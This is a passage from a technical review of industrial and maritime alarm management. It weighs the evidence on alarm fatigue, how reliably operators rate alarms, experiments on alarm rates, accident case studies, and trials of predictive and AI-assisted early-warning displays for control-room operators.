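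Kragt and Bonten's 7% is a share of all the alarms that sounded, so an alarm that sounded 500 times counted 500 times. The 26% comes from lists of ten typical alarms, in which each alarm counts once. Needless alarms often repeat, so the share of alarms that need action is usually lower when every occurrence is counted. The ship data fit this pattern. Officers said that 29% of typical alarms needed action, but The Maritime Executive reports that crews judged fewer than 10% of the alarms that sounded to be worth acting on.

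An alarm that needs no action may still be useful to someone. Engineers in the ship survey divided their typical alarms into four groups.

| What the officer does with the alarm | Engine control room | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action | 32% | 26% |
| Brings up another screen and watches closely | 24% | 18% |
| Notes it as useful information | 28% | 25% |
| Reads it and quickly forgets it | 16% | 32% |

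By the standards' definition, only the first group and any in the second that call for a timely check are alarms. The engineers still found most of the others useful, which matters for projects that remove alarms.

When a major upset occurred, 38% of the engineers and 19% of the bridge officers said they were "always" forced to accept alarms without time to read them. Only about 15% of all respondents said this "never" happened. These answers are evidence of overload. On one ship, two engineers had to stop all other work during an upset to acknowledge alarms and end the noise, because the system let them acknowledge only one at a time.

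A letter from a cruise ship's captain gives more direct evidence of fatigue. On some arrivals, the ship's route alarm sounded every 10 or 15 seconds on 12 unsynchronised displays. It reached 85 decibels on a bridge where the normal level was 55 to 60, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain wrote that the whole bridge team suffered from alarm fatigue and was more likely than it should be to miss an important alarm. This is a skilled witness's judgement of a risk, and the letter does not describe the team missing an important alarm.

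Researchers in Germany inspected alarm systems at 15 control-room workplaces in several industries. None met all the design recommendations in the literature and standards. This supports the view that poor alarm systems are common, but the inspections did not measure how operators respond to alarms.

### Operators who disagree about the same alarm

All these opinion figures depend on operators being able to say reliably which alarms are useful. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, tested this for the Alarm Usefulness Questionnaire, the standard form for rating alarms. The operator puts each alarm into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance.

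The form first appeared in an appendix to Bransby and Jenkinson's report for HSE, which did not explain how they developed it. They combined the answers into a single score using weights they described as fairly arbitrary. EEMUA 191 adopted the form in 1999 and suggested that plants aim for a score below 2.0. Atkinson traces how the early caveats about the form dropped out of later editions. By the third edition in 2013, EEMUA 191 presented the score as a benchmark without any caveat.

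Two operators in a working plant almost never receive the same alarm in the same circumstances, so it is hard to check whether they would rate it alike. Atkinson therefore used a simulator at a British process plant that copied the real control room, including its screens, keyboards and alarm sounds. During their regular refresher training, qualified operators with at least three years' experience each completed a scripted exercise of about 90 minutes, with faults on a fixed timetable so that everyone received the same alarms in the same order. Alarms arrived at two to four per ten minutes, a typical industrial rate.

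Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in the first exercise. Seven took part in the second, with 23 alarms, but Atkinson dropped one whose answers were mostly ambiguous. Some people did both exercises, so Atkinson analysed the two separately.

The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same alarm and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the operators agreed no more than chance would produce. Atkinson treated the categories as a ranking, so "action" against "nuisance" counted as a larger disagreement than "action" against "check".

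| Exercise | Operators | Alarms | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 28 | 0.175 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Second | 6 | 23 | 0.196 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

In the first exercise, the operators' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.175, meaning they disagreed only 17.5% less than expected by chance. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 when wrong conclusions would have serious consequences, and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

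Atkinson printed every rating, so readers can see how far the operators agreed. All 13 operators agreed that one alarm required action. For another, two chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use". Of the 24 alarms that all 13 operators rated, one operator put 18 under "action" and another put five there.

The disagreement is just as serious for nuisance alarms. Of the same 24 alarms, six operators placed none under "little use" or "nuisance". Two operators placed five there, but they had only two alarms in common. A plant that used the form to decide which alarms to remove would get no list from six operators and a different list from each of the others.

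Any count of nuisance alarms that relies on a few operators' opinions is therefore shaky, and so is a comparison between two plants that each asked a handful of people. Averaging helps. If alpha behaves like the reliability coefficients used for psychological tests, the average of k operators' ratings has a reliability of about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

With an alpha of 0.175, the average rating of 13 operators would have a reliability of 0.73, and a plant would need 19 operators to reach 0.80. Individual differences matter less to the overall figures in the HSE survey, which questioned 96 operators, and the ship survey, which questioned 65. The questionnaire in those surveys asked operators to recall typical alarms, and Atkinson did not test it. When operators use the form in a live control room, averaging is seldom possible because only the person on shift can rate each alarm.

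People might agree more if the form were improved. Its categories overlap, because an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked it and noted it, and it comes with a page of instructions but no training. Some of the alarms may also have been ambiguous, in which case the disagreement shows a feature of the alarm system that would be useful for the plant to know. The two exercises involved only one plant and at most 13 people. Operators at different plants would have less training in common, so they might agree even less.

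A false alarm is easier to count than a nuisance alarm because an engineer can check the plant's records for a matching event. If a plant instead adjusts an anomaly score's alert threshold according to whether operators found each alert useful, the threshold could end up depending on who was on shift.

### How many alarms an operator can answer

Experiments time what people do, so they don't rely on opinion. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers, commissioned a series of them at Louisiana State University to test whether the guideline alarm rates were right.

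In the first experiment, engineering and construction management students ran a pipeline simulator for ten minutes at a time, receiving one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in each run. Their response times did not differ at the four lower rates but were significantly longer at 20 alarms. At that rate they maintained their performance on high-priority alarms by spending less time on the others. They also did better when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival. On this evidence, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which is the rate at which a flood begins under the standards.

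The students' limit lies between 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes, but the experiment can't narrow that range. It also used equal numbers of high-priority and low-priority alarms, whereas the guidelines recommend making about 5% of alarms high-priority.

The second experiment tested working refinery operators and pipeline controllers in one-hour sessions at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes, with the recommended mix of priorities. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when low-priority alarms began to queue. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, reports that response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

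The queue grows because alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. When 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator who needs 26 seconds for each can finish 23, which leaves seven waiting. At these rates, about 40 would be waiting after an hour.

The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. Both groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less, and the difference was not statistically significant, although 80% of them preferred the grouping. They had only one or two high-priority alarms to find at 30 alarms per ten minutes, while the students had three at ten alarms per ten minutes.

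These results suggest that the guideline limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes leaves experienced operators some margin. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who describe both experiments in Chemical Processing, call the guideline figures conservative. But the participants had almost nothing to do except answer alarms, unlike operators at a real console. Strobhar and Harvey accept that a target alarm rate means little unless the operator's other workload is also specified.

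Some alarms also take longer to handle than others. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* compares a stopped pump with a high tank level. The operator restarts the pump or switches to the spare, but a high level may have many causes. An operator might deal with several stopped pumps in ten minutes but only a few high levels in an hour. An experiment in which people handle an alarm in 26 seconds does not test the guideline target, which allows ten minutes per alarm.

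The Louisiana experiments tested overload for up to an hour, so they cannot show the effects of the same rates over months. An operator can easily keep up with 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, the average for the 37 consoles, but would receive about 30,000 alarms in a year of 180 twelve-hour shifts. If 7% needed action, as Kragt and Bonten found, nearly 28,000 would not. Operators could therefore learn to ignore alarms even at a rate they can comfortably handle for an hour.

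### Longford and other accidents

The accident that best fits the idea of alarm fatigue occurred at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998. Explosions killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks, according to *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from HPOG, a group of oil and gas companies that works on human factors. Operators at Longford received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. One earlier incident had produced 8,500 alarms.

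Operators at Longford had come to ignore alarms routinely, even on ordinary days, which is much closer to alarm fatigue in the strict sense than the overload at Milford Haven. It is hard to say how much this practice contributed to the explosion. The Royal Commission put most weight on Esso's failure to train its operators in the hazard that caused the accident, the return of warm oil to metal that had become brittle with cold. Operators who did not know about that hazard might have misjudged an alarm even if they had read it carefully.

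Longford's alarm rate was also unremarkable. Its 300 to 400 alarms a day work out to 2.1 to 2.8 per ten minutes, and the average for the 37 consoles was 2.3. If that rate were enough on its own to cause a disaster, disasters would be far more common. It may have been one necessary cause among several, but nobody can establish that from a single plant.

Accident investigators can reconstruct events by counting the alarms in the log, working out which ones operators acknowledged and asking people what they were thinking. But they cannot rerun the accident with fewer alarms to see whether the outcome would change. They also know which alarm turned out to matter, so ignoring it can look more careless than it did when it was one of 300 that day. And because they study plants that had accidents, they learn little about plants where operators ignored just as many alarms without an accident.

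Lloyd's Register says alarm fatigue contributed directly to three ship accidents: the blackout on the cruise ship Viking Sky, a fire on the polar supply ship MPV Everest and the loss of the crew transfer vessel Umoe Ventus. But on Viking Sky, about 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds after the power failed, which is overload rather than fatigue. Using one term for both problems overstates the number of fatigue accidents.

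Broader accident counts are even weaker evidence of alarm fatigue. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* cites a US National Transportation Safety Board review of 13 accidents on pipelines carrying hazardous liquids. The remote monitoring and control system played some role in ten of them, but that role could equally have been a confusing screen, late leak detection or an ignored alarm.

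### What happens when a plant cuts its alarms

If needless alarms make operators respond badly, removing them should make operators respond better. Projects that remove alarms usually succeed in lowering the count.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe how one of them spent a week working with the engineers of the cruise ship with the spa pool on its ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six, which had produced 101,925 alarms in the previous six months, about 21% of the total. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had produced 121,600. According to Lloyd's Register, another cruise ship cut its alarms by 32% in a week.

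Most of the causes were in the equipment. In the steam plant, for example, valves mounted the wrong way round made the controllers work in reverse, which set off temperature alarms on two tanks. Raising the alarm limit would have hidden the fault. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues advise fixing the process before changing the alarms.

The figures for the first ship are retrospective. Their total almost exactly equals the number of alarms the ten had produced in the previous six months, so they hold only if none of the ten returns and no new ones take their place. The list of the ten most frequent alarms had already changed between 2023 and the start of the project. The paper also reports no measurement of how the crew responded to alarms afterwards.

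Studies on land also tend to report alarm counts without showing that fewer alarms help operators. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues cite a comparison of similar manufacturing units at one site. Engineers had reviewed every alarm on the newer units, which averaged about one alarm per ten minutes, while the older units had several times as many. In three months, the newer units tripped once and the older ones ran steadily. One trip is too few to show that reviewing alarms did harm, but the comparison also gives no evidence that it helped people run the plant. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists other techniques for reducing alarms, and the typical results are also counts, such as an 80% cut in alarms on helicopter flights.

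The few experiments that measured performance found little gain from reducing alarms. Stanton and colleagues review two from the 1980s. In one, Sanquist and Fujita cut alarms by 80% and colour-coded the rest by importance. Operators then took longer to bring the plant under control and made more control actions, which Sanquist and Fujita thought might reflect better diagnosis. In the other, Baker and colleagues tested a different system for reducing alarms and could not show that it improved performance.

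Stanton and colleagues suggest that an alarm needing no action may still help an operator follow what the plant is doing, and that removing it forces the operator to search for the information. The ship officers' answers support this, since they described about a quarter of their typical alarms as useful information. Moving such messages to a separate list, as ISA's distinction between alarms and alerts implies, would keep the information available without interrupting the operator.

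Stanton and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of the share that matter. Forty-five people sorted messages on a scrolling list into target alarms and others while doing a second task. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the share of targets made no significant difference.

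This result seems to conflict with the cry-wolf experiments, in which people answered fewer alarms when most were false, but the tasks were different. In the sorting task, the text of each message showed whether it was a target, so people didn't have to decide whether to trust it. With only five people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The experiment suggests that slowing the stream of messages helps people who must read every one, until the rate is manageable.

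The most realistic test took place in a full simulator of a nuclear plant in Norway. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000), a study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials. One filtering method removed about 50% of the alarms, and a stricter one about 75%. The operators preferred the strictest filtering and did not identify any important information that it had removed. Yet every crew detected and handled the disturbances in every condition, and the filtering had little effect on plant performance, workload or awareness of the situation.

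The crews coped well with all the alarms switched on, so filtering had little room to improve their results. O'Hara and colleagues attribute the small effects partly to all the alarm systems being well designed and partly to operators being able to get information elsewhere. Filtering might help more in a badly designed system. With only six crews, the study could also have missed a modest gain.

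Eleven operators at a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a simulated compressor trip, which raised about 250 alarms with the ordinary system and about five with alarms that adapted to the plant's state. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports that the operators felt their workload was much lower with five alarms. But the plant burned off, or flared, about the same amount of gas before they found a second fault, a valve that their screen wrongly showed as closed. Automation that cut the operator's own control moves from about 120 to eight did reduce the flaring.

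The article nevertheless concludes that alarm design and automation together cut response time, workload and flaring by 35% to 70%. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), reports that alarm design significantly affected workload and performance. Its statistical test considered workload and performance together, so a large effect on workload could produce that result even if flaring barely changed. According to the highlights that treat the two measures separately, automation lowered workload and improved performance, while adaptive alarms only lowered workload. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, which made the second fault easier to find among 250 alarms than it would be in a real upset.

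Lower workload is a benefit, and operators consistently preferred fewer alarms across studies. But none of these experiments could detect an effect on alarm fatigue, because the operators were in the simulator for only a few hours and arrived alert and expecting trouble. If the main benefit of removing needless alarms is that operators still believe the remaining ones a year later, a session lasting a few hours would not show it.

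Safety studies need to estimate how often operators respond correctly to alarms. Many assume a failure rate of one in ten, and Atkinson points out that they do so without real justification. A plant could start to replace that assumption with its own records. It could measure the time from each remaining high-priority alarm to the operator's first corrective action, before and after removing its most frequent alarms. It could do this over several months, preferably with a similar unit left unchanged for comparison. Time to acknowledgement would be a poor measure, because operators who accept alarms without reading them will have the fastest times.

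## Do operators do better when they are warned earlier?

In the most direct experiment, students diagnosed faults in a simulated plant about 20 seconds sooner, but no more accurately, when their screen showed alarms before they sounded. In other simulator studies, people gained more from systems that also gave them the steps to take or carried out routine steps for them. Researchers have published little evidence from working control rooms, where false warnings and competing jobs matter most.

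### The Singapore experiment

Adhitya and colleagues tested their Early Warning display, which lists the alarms expected in the next few seconds, on 61 chemical engineering students. Each student played the operator of a depropanizer with 23 measurements, eight of which had alarms. Every scenario had a developing fault, such as a failing pump or a loss of feed, and the student chose its cause from nine options as soon as they felt ready. The right cause scored 1, a wrong cause in the same part of the unit scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0.

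Each student worked through three scenarios with predicted alarms and three without, and the order of the two sets was random. The first scenario in each set was practice, so 122 diagnoses with predictions and 122 without were scored.

| | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to diagnosis | 144 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Median time to diagnosis | 126 seconds | 101 seconds |
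| Mean accuracy, all students | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mean accuracy, 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy, 20 lowest scorers | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The difference in time was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.174). The times varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 0 to 40 seconds. Adhitya and colleagues also left out unusually slow diagnoses, four with predictions and two without, which probably exaggerates the gain slightly.

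The predictions appeared 8 to 45 seconds before the alarms, with an average of 28 seconds. For the first alarm in each scenario, the average was only 18 seconds, close to the 20 seconds that students saved. The students seem to have started sooner and then reasoned much as they would have without the predictions.

The students' mouse clicks support this. In the scenario with the failing pump, the prediction of the first alarm appeared after 10 seconds, and the alarm sounded after 24. Without predictions, 17 of 30 students opened the graph of the measurement concerned, on average nine seconds after the alarm. With predictions, 17 of 31 opened it, eight of them before the alarm, on average five seconds ahead.

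### Faster but no more accurate

Adhitya and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve because the display gives the same information, only earlier. They also suggest that students may have traded accuracy for speed. Accuracy fell most for the failing pump, from 0.73 to 0.60 (p = 0.071). At the average time of diagnosis in each condition, five alarms had sounded, and the students with predictions could also see that a sixth was coming. These students had at least as much alarm information as the others, but 21 fewer seconds to think about it and watch the trends.

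The weakest students account for the whole drop in accuracy. The averages imply that the middle group scored about 0.70 with or without predictions. The weakest students' fall from 0.46 to 0.29 is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence, especially as Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups from the scores afterwards. With predictions, these students opened fewer graphs (3.8 instead of 5.8 per task), and a larger share of those graphs were relevant to the fault. The display directed them to the right measurements, but they drew the wrong conclusion more often.

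About 77% of all the students rated the predictions helpful, so a plant that judged such a display by asking its users would miss the possible harm to the weakest of them.

### What the experiment leaves out

The students never saw a false prediction, since all 19 predicted alarms in the scored scenarios went on to sound, and every scenario contained a fault. In a plant, some predicted alarms will never sound, and operators will spend time checking them. Longer notice would make this worse, and *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) makes the same point about alerts to drivers. An experiment in which half the predictions were false would show whether the 20-second gain remains.

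Experienced operators might gain less than students because they may notice a rising trend without a prediction, or more because they may know better what to do with 28 seconds' notice. The strongest students saved about 14 seconds without losing accuracy, and operators might benefit similarly if they resemble those students. But an industrial operator may watch many units with hundreds of alarms, and Adhitya and colleagues say that a study with operators would need a larger plant to match.

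The students also only named the fault and did not correct it. Adhitya and colleagues propose a test that has people act on their diagnosis and measures how long the plant stays abnormal. A fast but wrong diagnosis would lengthen that time, so the measure would reflect both speed and accuracy.

Finally, 28 seconds is much shorter than the lead times that most forecasts aim for. If a vessel takes seven and a half minutes to go from alarm to trip, saving 20 seconds frees about 4% of the operator's time. With 20 minutes' notice, an operator could check a second gauge or send a colleague to look, which might improve accuracy, but the Singapore experiment can't show whether it would.

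### Support that includes the next step

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested earlier fault detection together with other kinds of operator support. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. Four groups had increasing levels of support. The first had a plain alarm list and paper procedures, the second had alarms coloured by priority, and the third had procedures on screen as well. The fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early and showed its likely consequences and how to recover.

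Every participant faced three faults. Two were fairly simple failures in the pressure control of a methanol tank, and the third was a cooling failure that could overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood.

| Support added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Little difference | Fewer errors, but less exact control settings |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response to one fault | No clear gain |
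| AI support | Faster reaction and recovery for both, with fewer alarms | No clear gain |

The AI support made a large difference for the simpler faults, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of the difference came from early detection, because the system also supplied the diagnosis and a shortened procedure. The Singapore display changed only the timing, and its benefit was modest. The two studies suggest that much of the benefit comes from telling people what to do next, although differences between the plants and tasks could also explain why one helped more than the other.

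In the alarm flood, the group with AI support acknowledged more alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors (p = 0.176). The study had only 21 people in each of the last two groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The task may also have limited how much good advice could help. Only a field operator could repair the cooling, so the person at the console had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes the repair took.

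Participants' ratings did not match their results. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, including the group with AI support.

The ethylene-plant test that Besuijen and colleagues describe in Chemical Processing supports the same conclusion. Reducing the number of alarms hardly changed how much gas was flared before operators found the stuck valve, but automating their routine moves reduced it. Each operator tried all four combinations of alarms and automation, with a different valve stuck each time. The researchers held the plant's feed constant, so the amount flared mostly reflects how long operators took to find the valve.

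The valve looked closed on the screen, so the operators had to notice that something else did not fit. The automation may have helped by taking over routine moves, which gave them more time to do this. The comparison somewhat favours the automation, because the plant had used it for about 20 years and the adaptive alarms were new to the operators.

### Reports from the field

Railways are moving from alarms about failed equipment toward warnings of equipment that may fail. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues studied how operators handle today's alarms, so that designers could take it into account (*Alarm handling for health monitoring*, 2016). They observed six operators in a London control room that supplies electric power to trains. In 18 hours, 22 alarms sounded, an average of one every 49 minutes, and 11 were expected because of testing or maintenance.

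Operators compared an unexpected alarm with other displays to check that it was real before accepting it. They rarely did this for expected alarms, which they usually confirmed by phone with the maintenance team. Operators described unexpected alarms that they first attributed to engineering work in the same area, and said that failing to notice the difference promptly would have caused major problems.

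Predictive warnings would make both habits riskier. If a circuit breaker may fail next week, the displays still show it working today, so an operator who checks the prediction against them as usual will find nothing wrong. A prediction about a section of track where people are working would also be easy to explain away. Operators often diagnosed alarms by comparing them with similar past cases, and Dadashi and colleagues recommend showing them that history on screen. A predictive warning could include the last few times the same pattern appeared and what happened next.

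Aircraft maintenance has gone further with predictive warnings. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. Boeing says an effective alert is hard to define because the industry has no standards for managing alerts from start to finish and the companies involved want different things. For example, an airline may be glad to have replaced a part before a holiday weekend, while the workshop that tests the part and finds it healthy may count the alert as false.

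Boeing describes a growing emphasis on judging predictive models by the actions that follow their alerts as well as by their accuracy. An accurate alert can prevent a failure only if someone acts on it. Judging models this way requires airlines, suppliers and repair shops to share their records.

In Britain, the water regulator Ofwat is funding Smart Alarm Management, a project meant to help control rooms use AI to find the causes of alarms and prevent floods, pollution and supply interruptions. *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* (Water Online, November 2026) reports that the project began in July and has completed its technical designs and a plan for the AI. A second team is writing alarm guidelines for water companies, starting from oil and gas industry standards. Designs and plans cannot show whether controllers will make better decisions. The project could find out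 by recording how controllers respond now, before it installs anything, and comparing that with how they respond afterward.

### Graded warnings

The form of a warning can affect whether people use it well. A single threshold discards much of the detector's information, because a score just over it produces the same warning as one far beyond it. A likelihood alarm keeps some of this information by using two or more levels, such as amber for "possible" and red for "likely".

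The daily model from the earlier example gives 3.6 true and 3.6 false warnings a year at a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations. Suppose the plant shows warnings with scores above 3.6 standard deviations in red and the rest in amber.

| Level | True warnings a year | False warnings a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.0 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Amber | 1.6 | 3.55 | 31% |
| One level for all | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |

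The detector and the total number of warnings are the same in each case. With two levels, an operator can act on red at once and check amber first. But the 97% figure depends on the scores following a normal curve far out in the tail, and with two red warnings a year, the plant would need many years to check that figure.

Experiments on likelihood alarms have had mixed results. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave people a tracking task and a monitoring task, with graded warnings in colour or synthetic speech. The warnings could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. Wiczorek and Manzey also compared graded with two-state alarms, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and did better on both tasks, and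 they did best when they could also check the alarms. But student pilots gained nothing from a third alert level in Wickens and Colcombe's traffic-display experiments.

These experiments graded warnings about the present, so they do not show how people respond to a graded forecast.

### Probabilities and reasons

A system can also show the probability itself. If the probability is calibrated, this helps an operator who knows how the consequences of acting and waiting compare. Horvitz and Barry proposed screens that show probabilities to people making urgent decisions, but as *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* notes, they did not test the effect on people's performance. A natural frequency, such as "12 of the last 40 warnings like this were followed by an alarm", may be easier to use than "30%", and it also shows how many past warnings the estimate is based on.

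Giving reasons for a warning can help the operator check it. For the rising tank, the system could show the level, its limit, the forecast line and the transfer schedule, so the operator could see whether the forecast had allowed for the pump stopping at 14:50. But in the railway control room, operators took about twice as long over alarms with too much information as over alarms with too little, although this compares only 11 alarms.

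Feedback about past warnings might help people judge future ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* compared aids of high and low sensitivity, with and without feedback on performance. People's trust after training was weakly correlated (0.31) with how far they relied on the "let pass" signals, accounting for about a tenth of the variation, but it was not related to whether they complied with the warnings.

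### A ranked list or an interruption

A maintenance engineer who reads a ranked list each morning can tolerate far more false warnings than an operator who hears each one as an alarm. If the engineer spends five minutes on each of the ten highest scores, the review takes 50 minutes a day, no matter how many scores cross a threshold. The engineer also chooses when to do it. EDF's experts liked the ranked list in TAMIS, though they were reviewing production forecasts rather than running a plant.

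A warning can wait for its lead time minus the time needed to act, and a list is fast enough if someone will read it within that time. If a bearing has 60 days left and the part takes three weeks to arrive, the warning can wait 39 days, so a weekly list is enough. For the tank with 40 minutes left, switching to the spare takes 25 minutes, so the warning can wait only 15 minutes and someone needs to be told immediately.

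### Does a prediction belong in the alarm list?

A forecast can meet the standards' definition of an alarm, since a tank on course to overfill is already behaving abnormally even if its level is still normal. The harder requirement to meet is usually the operator's response, which, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue*, should be defined in advance and fit the time available. A prediction does not qualify if the operator has to work out what to do or if it arrives too late for the response.

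A prediction also needs to add something to the ordinary alarm. If the operator can comfortably deal with the problem after the limit alarm sounds, a predicted alarm just adds a second interruption for the same event.

| Warning | Time needed to act | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mill will shut down in 20 minutes | 15 minutes, but the limit alarm leaves 8 | Alarm list |
| Tank will reach its limit in 40 minutes | 25 minutes to switch tanks | Alarm list, if the probability justifies switching |
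| Tank will reach its limit in 40 minutes | 2 minutes to close a valve | Trend display, with the limit alarm as the prompt |
| Bearing will wear out in 60 days | 3 weeks to get a part | Maintenance list |
| Anomaly score is high, cause unknown | Unknown | Engineer's ranked list |

The same forecast appears twice in the table because its position depends on the remedy. Engineers therefore have to decide case by case where to send a model's outputs, rather than sending them all to the same screen.

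The Singapore display showed predictions both in a separate pane and in the alarm list. Each prediction disappeared once its alarm sounded, but predictions could still crowd the list during an alarm flood. If alarms arrive at 25 a minute, as they did at Milford Haven, and each prediction appears 28 seconds ahead, the list will hold about 12 predicted alarms at any moment, mixed with the real ones. Operators need to see at a glance which events have happened. It would be safer to show predictions only in a separate pane, or to replace all 12 with one line naming their likely cause.

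### When an operator's response counts as a safety measure

A plant may want to claim that an early warning makes an accident less likely. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) explains that British sites with major accident hazards must show the Health and Safety Executive that their alarm systems were properly designed and that someone manages and reviews them. The requirements increase when the safety case relies on an operator's response.

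HSE treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's action and the equipment the operator uses, such as a valve, as a single safety function. Every part has to work for the plant to claim the benefit. If the plant claims that the function cuts the risk by a factor of up to ten, HSE classes it as low-integrity. A function with a larger claimed reduction falls under the standard for safety instrumented systems, which also covers automatic trips. Alarms in both classes are "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than ordinary ones.

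Offshore regulators look for evidence that a company has identified the responses it relies on and assessed whether they will be reliable, according to Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*. In a 2026 abstract published by EEMUA, human factors specialists from the regulator report that inspectors often find operators who misunderstand what an alarm means or are unsure what to do about it. Forecast warnings add a probability and a time, which operators could also misunderstand.

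Safety studies can rarely credit a predictor alone with much risk reduction, because the operator must also respond correctly. Suppose the predictor warns of 90% of events and the operator responds correctly to 90% of true warnings, the rate that many such studies assume. Together they prevent 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of events and miss 19%, which reduces the risk by a factor of about five. If operators have learned from false warnings to act on only half of all warnings, they prevent only 45% of events, and the risk falls by a factor of less than two.

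The plant cannot multiply the predictor's benefit by that of its ordinary alarm, because the two can fail together. If both use the same level sensor and it sticks at 70%, neither will warn. A distracted operator may also miss both. The safest way to use a predictor is to add it to the existing alarms and trips without reducing either.

### Running the predictor silently first

A new predictor should start with a silent trial, in which operators do not see its warnings. Engineers can then correct bad thresholds before operators learn to distrust the system. The trial has to last long enough to include real events.

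Engineers can use the trial to count false warnings per shift and to measure how far ahead of the limit alarm the predictor warns. They should also record when the operator first acted. Suppose the predictor would have warned at 14:30 of an alarm at 15:10, and the operator, already watching the level, opened a drain at 14:35. The warning would have come 40 minutes before the alarm but only five minutes before the operator acted. Plants usually have the data for this comparison because their control systems log manual actions, but Amazu and colleagues say that plants rarely analyse these logs.

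Someone has to watch the trial as it runs. If the predictor gives a credible warning of a dangerous event, that person should call the control room, even though the call spoils one data point. The plant should decide in advance which warnings justify a call.

A silent trial cannot show how operators will respond to warnings. The next step could be a simulator session that mixes true and false predictions in roughly the proportion found in the trial and requires operators to correct the fault as well as name it. The plant could then introduce the warnings on one unit and keep recording how quickly operators there respond to ordinary alarms. Operators who come to rely on predictions may watch the plant less closely when none appear, and a predictor that catches 90% of events gives no warning of the other 10%.
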